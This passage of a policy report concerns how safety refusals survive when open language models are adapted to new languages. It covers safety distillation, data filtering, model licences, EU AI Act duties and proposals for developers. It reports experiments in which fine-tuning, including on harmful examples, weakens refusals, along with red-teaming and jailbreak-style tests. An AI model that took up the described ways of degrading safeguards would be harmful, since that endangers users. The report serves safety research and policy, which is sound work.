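Few developers who adapt models can afford to pretrain one from scratch. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues tried to copy the safety of a pretrained model into others. Their teacher was SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model from *Safety Pretraining*. The students were ordinary base models, including two larger Llama models.

The student writes its own answer to a prompt from the safety data. At each token, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two models give to the student's likeliest next tokens, and train the student to reduce

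sum of p × log(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives a 0.5 probability to a word that would begin a set of harmful instructions, and the teacher gives it 0.05. That word alone adds about 1.15 to the total, so training pushes its probability down. The researchers combine this with ordinary instruction tuning to preserve the student's abilities. The Llama models divide text into different tokens from SafeLM's, so for them the method first matches up groups of tokens that cover the same stretch of text.

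The researchers then trained each model on school mathematics and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. They measured general ability before the mathematics training, as the average score on four tests.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, before → after mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.2% → 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.6% → 14.2% | 48.0% |
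| SmolLM2 1.7B, taught by SafeLM | 0.2% → 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary safety training | 0.6% → 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, taught by SafeLM | 1.7% → 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training | 0.5% → 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, taught by SafeLM | 0.4% → 11.9% | 54.5% |

The safety carried over, though less fully to the Llama models. Having the student write the answers mattered. When SmolLM2 learned from answers SafeLM had written instead, the rate after training on mathematics was 15.5%, no better than with ordinary safety training.

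SafeLM itself is a weak model. It scored 26.6% on a knowledge test where random guessing would score 25%, although Maini and colleagues had reported no loss on standard benchmarks. Some of its apparent safety may come from being unable to give useful answers to harmful requests. That can't explain all of it, because the students became safer while keeping their abilities.

The advantage shrank when the later training included harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, harmful requests succeeded 51.0% of the time for the SmolLM2 student and 57.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. With 20% or more, there was no real difference.

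One model's lack of knowledge can also be transferred to another. Shang and colleagues used a *Deep Ignorance* model to train Zephyr 7B, which had learned the restricted biology, to predict text on the subject badly. After mathematics training, Zephyr's score on that biology rose by less than a point, to 32.0%. The score of a version that had gone through a standard unlearning method rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

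For a team working on Hausa, this is the most practical of the pretraining methods, since the teacher is small and its safety data is public. But SafeLM learned from English web pages, so it could hardly judge an answer in Hausa. The team could transfer the English refusals first and teach the model Hausa afterwards, although further training on school mathematics problems is a very mild test of whether the refusals would survive this.

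### What a new language could bring back

None of these studies trained a filtered or safety-pretrained model on a new language. There is good evidence that a model can relearn a filtered subject from text about it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), relearning took 92 million tokens on the subject after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after unlearning. Whether ordinary text in a new language would include that much can only be inferred.

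A rough calculation suggests it usually wouldn't. AfriqueLLM used about 26 billion tokens, so 92 million would be 0.35% of the total. News and religious writing in Hausa or Igbo probably contains much less virology than that. The English text in the mix, about a billion tokens for AfriqueLLM, is a more likely source. The loosest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed 0.9% of English pretraining documents and the strictest 8.4%. At those rates, the filters would remove roughly 9 to 84 million tokens of AfriqueLLM's English text, many of them harmless. One adaptation might therefore restore part of the missing knowledge, and several in a row might restore more. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtering code, so an adapting developer could at least run it on the English part.

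Filtering the rest would be harder, because the *Deep Ignorance* term list and classifier came from English papers and nobody has reported how they perform in other languages. Some Latin names would still match in Swahili, but not in Amharic, which has its own script. Guard models' poor results in African languages give some reason for pessimism, as does a test of a privacy filter in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026). When its screening step had instructions only in English, the filter stopped every leak for questions in English, German and Chinese, but let a sizeable share through in Swahili.

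A developer could translate the text into English before filtering it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work in which translating first beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. Translating billions of tokens would be expensive, though, and losing text to a cautious filter is a bigger problem when text is scarce. One large web collection has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). A developer working on Javanese could not replace every discarded document the way O'Brien and colleagues could.

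Whether filtering works probably depends most on the type of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model whose makers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of its pretraining data. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with a few examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for tendencies such as abusiveness or a willingness to help with crime. The result from *Safety Pretraining* is consistent with this, though both studies used small models.

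It seems reasonable to extend this to self-harm and to the local harms in the Indonesian and African test sets, but no experiment has tested that. Writing a phishing email in the name of a refugee agency takes no specialist knowledge. Recognising a false rumour about an ethnic conflict also requires some knowledge of the conflict, so filtering out that history could make a model's answers worse.

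For these harms, adding text looks more promising than removing it, and an adapting developer may be able to add it without the upstream developer's help. Tice and colleagues tried adding their stories only at the end, in a billion tokens of continued pretraining, half of which were new. After the usual safety training, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such text throughout pretraining. Adapting developers could mix refusals and explanations written in Hausa into the Hausa text, then check whether the model refuses more reliably than one that gets the same examples only during instruction tuning.

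## What licences and model cards say about new languages

The developer adapting a model usually decides whether to mix in refusals or add a chat vector. Upstream developers set out this division of labour in the licence and model card they publish with a model. The licence gives the terms for using and changing the model, and the model card describes the model, its intended uses and its tests.

### Llama 3.1 beyond its eight languages

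Many of the adapted models in earlier sections come from Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. The *Llama 3.1 8B* card lists eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Use in any other language is out of scope, but a note says developers may fine-tune the model for more languages if they follow the licence and the acceptable use policy. These developers "are responsible for ensuring" that use in the added languages is "safe and responsible".

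According to Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), the company did not tune Llama 3.1 for safety in other languages. In the model card, Meta also strongly discourages developers from letting the model converse in those languages without fine-tuning and extra controls. The warning is justified, since the unadapted chat model rarely gave safe answers in Basque.

But Meta presents fine-tuning as part of the solution in the card and doesn't warn that it can also weaken refusals that already work. Qi and colleagues had shown this in 2023, using Meta's own fine-tuning recipe for Llama 2. Meta tells developers to test and tune for safety before deployment, and it recommends building a test set for each use. However, the card gives no refusal rates by language, so developers adapting the model have no baseline to compare with. Meta also tells developers to deploy safeguards such as Llama Guard 3,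 but that model covers only the same eight languages.

The Llama licence also applies to adapted versions of the model. Anyone who distributes one must include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama". AI Singapore's Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B-IT follows the naming rule, which helps to identify the model it was adapted from. The Turkish model Defne-llama3.1-8B seems to break the rule, because "llama" is in the middle of its name.

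Meta offers no warranty for Llama, and a developer who adapts the model must indemnify Meta against third-party claims over the developer's use or distribution of it. If someone harmed by a Hausa version of Llama sued Meta, the three-person project that made it could in principle have to cover Meta's costs.

The acceptable use policy bans using the model, or letting others use it, for fraud, violence, unlicensed medical practice and much else. It doesn't require developers to preserve the model's refusals when they adapt it. The closest it comes is requiring them to tell users about "any known dangers of your AI system". A developer who never tested a model in Newari would therefore not have to disclose that it helps with fraud in that language, because they wouldn't know.

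### Gemma 4, gpt-oss, Tiny Aya, Qwen and DeepSeek

Gemma 4 and gpt-oss have looser licence terms than Llama, and Tiny Aya has stricter ones. The table's last column covers only tests that the upstream developer reports in the model card.

| Model family | Licence | Use restrictions on adapted models | Languages | Base model released? | Test after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own | Yes | 8 supported | Yes | None |
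| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None | Over 35 supported, over 140 in pretraining | Yes | None |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | None beyond obeying the law | Not specified | No | For dangerous abilities |
| Tiny Aya | Non-commercial, with a use policy | Yes | Over 70 | Yes | None |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the work for any purpose if they keep the licence text and notices. In its model card for *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" and a large improvement over Gemma 3, but it gives no figures and names no languages, so the claim is hard to apply to Zulu or Twi. In AfriGuard, this model was much less safe in African languages than in English.

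OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is the only one of the four cards that includes a fine-tuning test. For the test, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous in biology and hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that the resulting model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The test estimates how much harm a hostile developer could do, so it doesn't show whether a model will still refuse harmful requests after training on 200 million tokens of Hausa. OpenAI also warns that some developers will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

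OpenAI declined to name the languages that gpt-oss supports, VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b*. The model card does give scores on a knowledge exam in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b scored 81.2% in Spanish and 50.1% in Yoruba. These scores measure knowledge, so a developer can't infer refusal rates from them. OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long, and its only firm requirement is to "comply with all applicable law".

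Cohere built Tiny Aya for local adaptation, but on stricter terms. According to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base*, anyone who wants to use the model commercially must contact the company's sales team. Cohere Labs' use policy covers "models or model derivatives" and bans generating synthetic data for commercial purposes. The ban could apply to a developer who saves the chat model's own refusals for replay, one of the least resource-intensive protections. Nikkumbh and colleagues did this with Tiny Aya for research, but a company doing it for a product would probably breach the policy.

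The tiny-aya-base card contains no safety results and refers readers to a technical report for details. It also lists the model's size as 111 billion parameters instead of 3.35 billion, apparently because someone copied the text from a larger model's card.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison for Qwen and DeepSeek. In January 2026, the researchers examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Of these, 96 were Qwen models, nearly all licensed under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so a team in Kampala could read everything that came with a Qwen model without learning that the policy exists. Qwen's cards also contained fewer safety-related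 terms than Meta's or Google's.

Chae and colleagues report that DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to its main models. Its distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, come under the permissive MIT licence together with the terms of whichever model DeepSeek started from. A developer adapting a DeepSeek model therefore has to check the licence of the exact model it downloads, and sometimes that of the model DeepSeek started from.

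### Did Cohere leave Aya 101's safety testing to others?

Aya 101, which Cohere released in 2024, follows instructions in 101 languages. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* says that Aya 101's model card "explicitly defers red-teaming to the community". Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful answers to find a model's weaknesses.

In its *Model Card for Aya 101*, Cohere Labs refers readers to two sections of its research paper, *Aya Model* (2024), that cover reducing and measuring harm. The paper reports Cohere's own tests of bias, toxicity and harm in several languages. In the card, the company also says it hopes that releasing the model will allow the community to red-team it.

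More testing was needed. *MPO* (2025), which presents a method for improving safety in several languages, later tested Aya 101 and judged its safety training outside English "still limited". Cohere went further in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), which used harmful prompts that paid annotators had written in several languages, covering both local and global harms. Developers adapting a model need prompts like these for testing, but the experiments covered only English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic.

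Bajaj's team shows what volunteers can contribute. They tested Tiny Aya Global with harmful prompts that mixed English and another language, such as Hindi, in one sentence. Classifying every answer as either safe or unsafe would have given the model a safety score of 96%, but it refused only 66% of the time. Most of the other "safe" answers were confused; for example, the model sometimes treated the request as a translation exercise. The team also trained the model on harmful examples, and under one setting its safety declined sharply after about 50 of them. They had to narrow their plans because they lacked computing power, which seriously limits how far this work can be left to a community.

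### What adapted models disclose

An adapted model's card should at least tell readers which model it was built from (its parent) and whether anyone tested its refusals. Sunbird's card for Sunflower mentions no safety test and doesn't make the exact parent clear. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-fire*, which describes Cohere's own South Asian version of Tiny Aya, is clearer about the parent because its metadata names tiny-aya-base. AfriqueQwen's name at least identifies the model family it came from.

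Larger studies suggest such gaps are common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared about 320,000 fine-tuned models with their parents and found a different licence in 15% of the pairs. Some of these changes are harmless, such as a switch between two permissive licences, but licences generally moved from restrictive to open. When a Gemma model's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's terms at the time restricted how people could use the model and required developers to pass the agreement on with any adapted version. Someone downloading a relabelled model would see no sign of those restrictions.

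The parent's model card was also about twice as long as the child's on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing software-generated text. Length is a crude measure, because a short card that links to a good one may be enough for technical details. It isn't enough for safety, because the parent's test results describe the model before the new training, which may have weakened its refusals. Copying those results into the new card could mislead readers more than leaving them out.

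The losses can build up when people adapt models that others have already adapted. Models at least two steps from the original receive 7% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Someone who fine-tunes a Hausa model for a clinic may have no way to find out how the first adaptation changed the model's refusals.

Developers often neglect even the mild conditions of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,077 models with permissive labels that people had used in software, and 95.8% of them lacked the full licence text. The researchers warn that anyone who reuses such a model may have no legal permission to do so, though a lawsuit over a missing text file seems unlikely. Developers who omit a standard text that takes almost no effort to include will probably not pass on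 a detailed use policy either.

In an earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of the links between a model and a software project dropped restrictive licence terms. Licences written specifically for AI, which often restrict use, survived in only 0.4% of cases. These figures probably overstate violations, because a project whose code merely downloads Llama doesn't necessarily distribute it. But they suggest that few people who build on a model pay attention to its use restrictions.

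### Can anyone enforce a use policy?

Chae and colleagues doubt that use policies like Alibaba's are enforceable. A use policy restricts what people can do, so it generally binds only those who accepted it or had fair notice of it, whereas an open-source licence only gives permission and can take effect without anyone agreeing to it. American courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link that users don't have to click, which is a problem for Alibaba's policy. A policy can also conflict with the model's licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and lists every condition for passing the work on, which leaves little room for a separate document to restrict use.

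Llama's terms have a stronger legal basis because they are part of the licence, and Hugging Face asks users to accept them before downloading the model. But someone who adapts Llama can upload the result without requiring users to accept the terms. The next user may never have accepted them, so Meta would have to rely on copyright. Chae and colleagues think model weights may not qualify for copyright, which requires a human author. If they are right, Meta's terms become much weaker after the first adaptation.

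Upstream developers also can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Chae and colleagues therefore suggest relying less on courts and more on sites such as Hugging Face, which could require users to acknowledge safety information and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. They also propose a standard safety card where developers would disclose which models theirs was built from, where its safety training came from and what failures they found in testing. They would rewrite the Apache 2.0 licence for AI models and attach a use policy to it.

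The main objection to adding restrictions is that permissive licences make local adaptation possible. Sunbird could start from Qwen without negotiating with Alibaba or hiring a lawyer. Cohere chose Apache 2.0 for Aya 101 to further its mission of "multilingual technologies empowering a multilingual world". OpenAI gives similar reasons in its gpt-oss help pages, citing fine-tuning and keeping data on the user's own systems. It has also worked with the Swedish government on a Swedish version of gpt-oss.

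Developers need broad permission to change and share a model, but that is not a strong case against all use restrictions. Llama 3.1 has never had a permissive licence, yet people have adapted it to Turkish, Basque and several Southeast Asian languages. Cohere's ban on commercial use looks like a bigger obstacle. A company that wants to sell a Hausa health assistant can build it on Llama under Meta's terms, but would need a separate agreement to build it on Tiny Aya.

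Vague restrictions can also cause more trouble for local developers than for the companies that write them. Both OpenAI and Cohere require users to obey all applicable laws. In Thailand, insulting the monarchy is a crime, and the Thai annotators of *SEA-SafeguardBench* disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was harmful. A Thai developer whose model discusses such criticism could therefore break both Thai law and the model's licence.

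## Who is responsible in law after a model is adapted

Under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, a developer that adapts a model to Hausa and releases it under its own name usually doesn't become legally responsible for it. The EU's AI Act places duties on a model's "provider". Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but there is no rule for when the person doing the fine-tuning becomes the provider. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, filled this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

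These rules can apply to developers in Kampala or Jakarta, because the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, even if the download is free, as long as the developer does it in the course of a commercial activity.

### The one-third rule

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

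Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission considers the change significant if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

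The new provider's duties cover only the modification. It must document its own training, not Meta's or Alibaba's, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

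The guidelines describe the one-third figure as "indicative", and they don't bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### A worked example

For some large language models of the dense transformer type, which use all their parameters on every token, the guidelines approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training, which is about the size of Llama 3 8B:

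6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A developer then continues pretraining it on 50 billion tokens, more than AfriqueLLM used:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

The second figure is a third of one per cent of the first, about a hundredth of the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both, so the comparison depends only on tokens, and the developer would need more than 5 trillion of them to cross the threshold. No low-resource language has anywhere near that much text online. Even the fixed threshold, for developers who don't know the original compute, would allow almost 700 billion tokens.

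Safeguards can change with far less training than this. Even at a generous estimate of 1,000 tokens per example, the training in the Newari experiment took only about 0.001% of the original compute, yet the model gave many unsafe answers in English afterwards. The same amount of text can also affect safety very differently depending on which weights are trained. When Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted OLMo 2 7B, freezing the most important half of its weights prevented nearly all the loss of safety in English.

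Merging weights makes the compute count less clear. When a developer merges models, the European Commission includes the compute used to train the combined weights in the model's cumulative total. Read literally, this could require a team that averages an upstream chat model's weights with those of an adapted model, as the Chichewa project did, to count all the compute used to train the chat model. The Commission surely did not intend this, and the cumulative count applies only to models with systemic risk, but the guidelines give no example of a modifier who merges weights.

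### Compute as a test

Compute is almost useless for judging whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The Commission chose it as a rough measure of how much a model's abilities change, and it is imperfect even for that. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving finished models. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

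The case for keeping the one-third rule is mainly practical. Williams and colleagues suggest that a test for deciding whom to regulate should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. The one-third rule tracks risk poorly, but it is easy to measure and does not cover too many people. A developer can work out whether it applies before training starts, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

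A test based on refusals would measure the risk better but would be much harder to apply. Regulators would need agreed prompts and a reliable way to judge the responses in every language, and judge models are still unreliable in languages such as Amharic. A developer could also pass by making the model refuse nearly everything. Small losses of refusals are so common that the test might turn thousands of students and volunteers into regulated providers.

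Simply lowering the threshold would leave a bigger gap, which is in the duties themselves. A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to produce documents, but the Act doesn't require the model to refuse anything. If the threshold were 0.1% instead of a third, the developer in the example would have to produce more documents but could still release a model that helps with fraud in Hausa.

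The Act does judge modifications by their effects for high-risk AI systems, such as those that score exams or decide who gets a loan. For these systems, a "substantial modification" is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Regulators can apply this test because high-risk systems have to meet set requirements. There is no equivalent standard for the refusals of an 8-billion-parameter chat model, so a regulator would have nothing to measure a change against.

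### The exemption for open-source models

Many upstream developers escape part of the documentation as well, because the Act exempts open-source models that don't pose systemic risk.

| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
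| A representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

A model with open weights qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the provider doesn't charge for it. Under the guidelines, a licence is disqualified if it bans commercial use, as Tiny Aya's does, or if it requires very large users to obtain a separate licence. Llama 3.1 appears to fail on the second ground, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. Models under Apache 2.0, such as Gemma 4 and most of the Qwen family, should qualify if they don't pose systemic risk. A licence can include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses and still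 count as open-source.

Meta's licence is stricter than Alibaba's, so Meta probably has to give developers who build on its models more information than Alibaba does. A provider that isn't exempt has to explain its model's capabilities and limitations well enough for others to build on it. An exempt provider must still publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission expects the information on use to include at least the types of input and output, the capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building the model into a system. The Commission doesn't mention refusal rates by language, so a general warning about unsupported languages might be enough.

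The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights already provides a good deal of transparency. But it still requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because open weights reveal little about that data. They reveal just as little about the safety data, including which languages it covered, so the same reasoning would support asking open-source providers for a short account of their safety training.

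Even the full duty may not help everyone who adapts a model, because it is owed to companies that plan to build the model into an AI system. A volunteer who retrains the weights and only publishes the result has a weaker claim. A company with a product can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a new channel for these complaints.

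The compliance deadline also limits what adapting developers can demand from model providers. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, from which many of the models in earlier sections were adapted.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied to newer models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to fix or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

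So far, the AI Office seems to be focusing on the largest companies. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size is unlikely to examine a small Hausa model, whatever the rules require.

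The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments left the open-source exemption in place. The chapter on general-purpose models still has no rule for modifiers, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Commission's one-third guideline therefore remains the working test.

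One amendment does depend on safeguards. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such output when it is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list refusal training among the possible measures. The ban took effect this month.

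The ban has no compute threshold, and open-source systems are not exempt. Someone who adapts an image generator to take prompts in Hausa, and weakens its safeguards while doing so, could break the law after a few hours of training. The ban deals mainly with images, video and audio, so it hardly affects the text models in this field. But it is a useful precedent because it applies to the system as people receive it. Assessing that system is easier here than it would be for refusals in general, since the banned material is narrowly defined and looks the same in every language.

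A developer can also become responsible through the product it builds. If it turns an adapted model into a tool for scoring exams or assessing loans and sells it in the EU under its own name, it is the provider of a high-risk system, no matter how little it trained the model. 高 reports that the amendments delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028.

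### Rules in Asia, Africa and Latin America

Most developers in this field work outside Europe, in countries where binding AI laws are less common. Vietnam's National Assembly passed one, the Law on Artificial Intelligence, in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law distinguishes between developers, providers who put a system on the market under their own name, and deployers who use it professionally. Its definition of a developer includes people who fine-tune models and has no compute threshold, so a team adapting Llama to a minority language would count as a developer. However, most duties depend on how risky the finished system is, not on whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

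Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill imposes no duties unless it becomes law. The Senate's text distinguishes between developers, distributors and those who apply AI systems, but has no separate category for those who modify them.

India's AI Governance Guidelines, which its technology ministry released in November 2025, are voluntary and rely mainly on existing laws, with amendments where there are gaps. They distinguish developers, deployers and users, and suggest that liability should depend on each one's function, the level of risk and the care they took. This could suit adapted models well, since a developer who tested whether its model refuses harmful requests would be better placed to avoid liability than one who didn't. But the guidelines don't settle when someone who fine-tunes a model takes over the original developer's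 responsibility.

Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023. It addresses businesses and operators of electronic systems, but it isn't binding and doesn't distinguish between those who develop models and those who modify them. The government drafted presidential regulations on AI ethics and a national roadmap in 2025. Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 and Nigeria's national AI strategy are policy documents, so they don't impose duties on developers either. All three countries have data protection laws in force. These laws distinguish between those who decide how to use personal data and those who process it for them, which is little help in deciding who should be responsible when an adapted model no longer refuses harmful requests.

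Of these texts, only Vietnam's is a binding AI law that covers fine-tuning. A Kenyan or Indonesian developer might therefore face more detailed duties when offering a model in Europe than when offering it to speakers of the language it was adapted to.

### Should the law regulate adapting developers directly?

Four months before the Commission published its guidelines, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford argued that laws regulating only upstream developers leave a gap, because a later developer can undo the safeguards those laws require, sometimes without knowing it. Upstream developers can't foresee every modification, and later developers often know too little about the original model to spot the risks.

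One proposal is to start with voluntary guidance for both upstream developers and those who modify their models. Laws for upstream developers would also require them to reduce the risks from later modifications. Governments would regulate modifiers directly only when a modifier is likely to raise a risk to an unacceptable level and regulating the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk.

Many of the proposed upstream measures don't work for open-weight models. A company can vet customers, monitor their fine-tuning and cut off their access if they use the model through its servers, but not once they have downloaded the weights. Another proposal is for licences to prohibit fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards. But developers can't tell in advance whether their fine-tuning will do this, so a cautious developer might not adapt the model at all. For open models, it is more useful to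 test how well refusals survive later training and publish the results.

The possible duties for modifiers fit language adaptation better. They include testing the modified model, adding safeguards such as safety fine-tuning if the original ones have changed, and reporting incidents. The Indonesian repair needed only light training, which suggests that adding safeguards is feasible.

The main objection is the number of people such rules would cover. Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them modified versions of others. They acknowledge that compliance costs fall hardest on small developers, who might leave the market or ignore the law. A language with only one or two volunteer projects could end up with no model. They also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though such harm is difficult to trace.

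Even their direct regulation might not apply to most of the models in this field, because it applies only above a threshold of "unacceptable" risk. Many of their examples of such risk concern weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. A small model that helps with fraud or gives bad medical advice in Hausa would probably fall below the threshold.

One option is to leave responsibility for adapted models to tort law, under which people who suffer harm can sue. This avoids new rules for thousands of developers, but it only works after someone has been hurt. The victim would also have to show that the adaptation caused the harm, which is hard without test results from before and after the training.

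A duty to document the change would help with that and would take fairly little work. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could update the upstream developer's documentation instead of writing their own. For a new language, the update could name the exact parent model and report refusal test results for both models in English and the new language. A small team may have no reliable test in its language, so modifiers would have to be allowed to write "not tested". Even then, a clinic in Kano would learn more from the update than from most current model cards.

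## What upstream and adapting developers owe each other

Existing law requires very little of a company that releases an open model or of a team that teaches the model a new language. Researchers, civil society groups and governments have proposed that both do more, and a few of their proposals have become practice.

### Why upstream developers might owe something

Upstream developers have money and computing power that most adapting developers lack. They also hold the safety data and know what languages it covers, which nobody can learn from the weights. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) recommends funding test sets in more languages, reporting which languages a model covers and giving more researchers access to computing power. Kreutzer works at Cohere Labs, so the recommendations have at least one supporter inside a company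 that would have to act on them.

An adapting developer can't easily fill the gap from published research. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field concentrates on English and that other languages are falling further behind, even those with plenty of text online.

Upstream developers also benefit from other people's adaptations. In World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's longitude problem*, Marzieh Fadaee of Cohere Labs says that computing power is inevitably centralised but the knowledge multilingual models need is "very distributed". When Sunbird adapts Qwen to 67 African languages, Alibaba gains users it would have struggled to reach, without paying for the work.

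Meta and Cohere can hardly claim that they didn't expect other developers to adapt their models, since Meta's model card allows for it and Cohere designed Tiny Aya for it.

### Five things upstream developers could do

Upstream developers can release the base model alongside the chat model with almost no extra effort. Chat vectors require the base model, as does the recipe that Zamir and colleagues published, with code, for Chichewa and Māori.

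Companies could also share safety data. The harmful questions would be more useful to share than the refusals, since an adapting developer can already collect refusals by putting such questions to the chat model. A developer with a few thousand questions, sorted by type of harm, could use some for replay and the rest for testing. A company might worry that publishing its questions would show attackers which subjects its training neglected. It could hold back the most sensitive ones, such as those about biological weapons, and still release enough to help.

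The most valuable addition would be a standard adaptation test. Before releasing a chat model, the upstream developer would continue pretraining a copy on a fixed amount of text in one or two languages the model barely knows. It would then publish the settings it used and the refusal and over-refusal rates before and after, in both English and the new language. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 200 million tokens per language for OLMo 2. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as in the worked example on EU law, that is 1/75,000 of the original training data.

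A single test by Meta of a fine-tuned copy of Llama would give everyone who adapts the model a baseline, which each team now has to produce alone. Paying fluent readers to check the answers would probably cost more than the training. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before release to find out how dangerous it could become, so testing a modified copy is a familiar step. The result would only be a rough guide, because the damage from fine-tuning varies so much between languages, and a model that kept its refusals in Hausa might still lose them in Quechua.

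The other proposals are to pay for test sets and to warn people about known faults. A useful warning would name the affected languages and give the fault rates, unlike Meta's general advice about unsupported languages.

### The case against upstream duties

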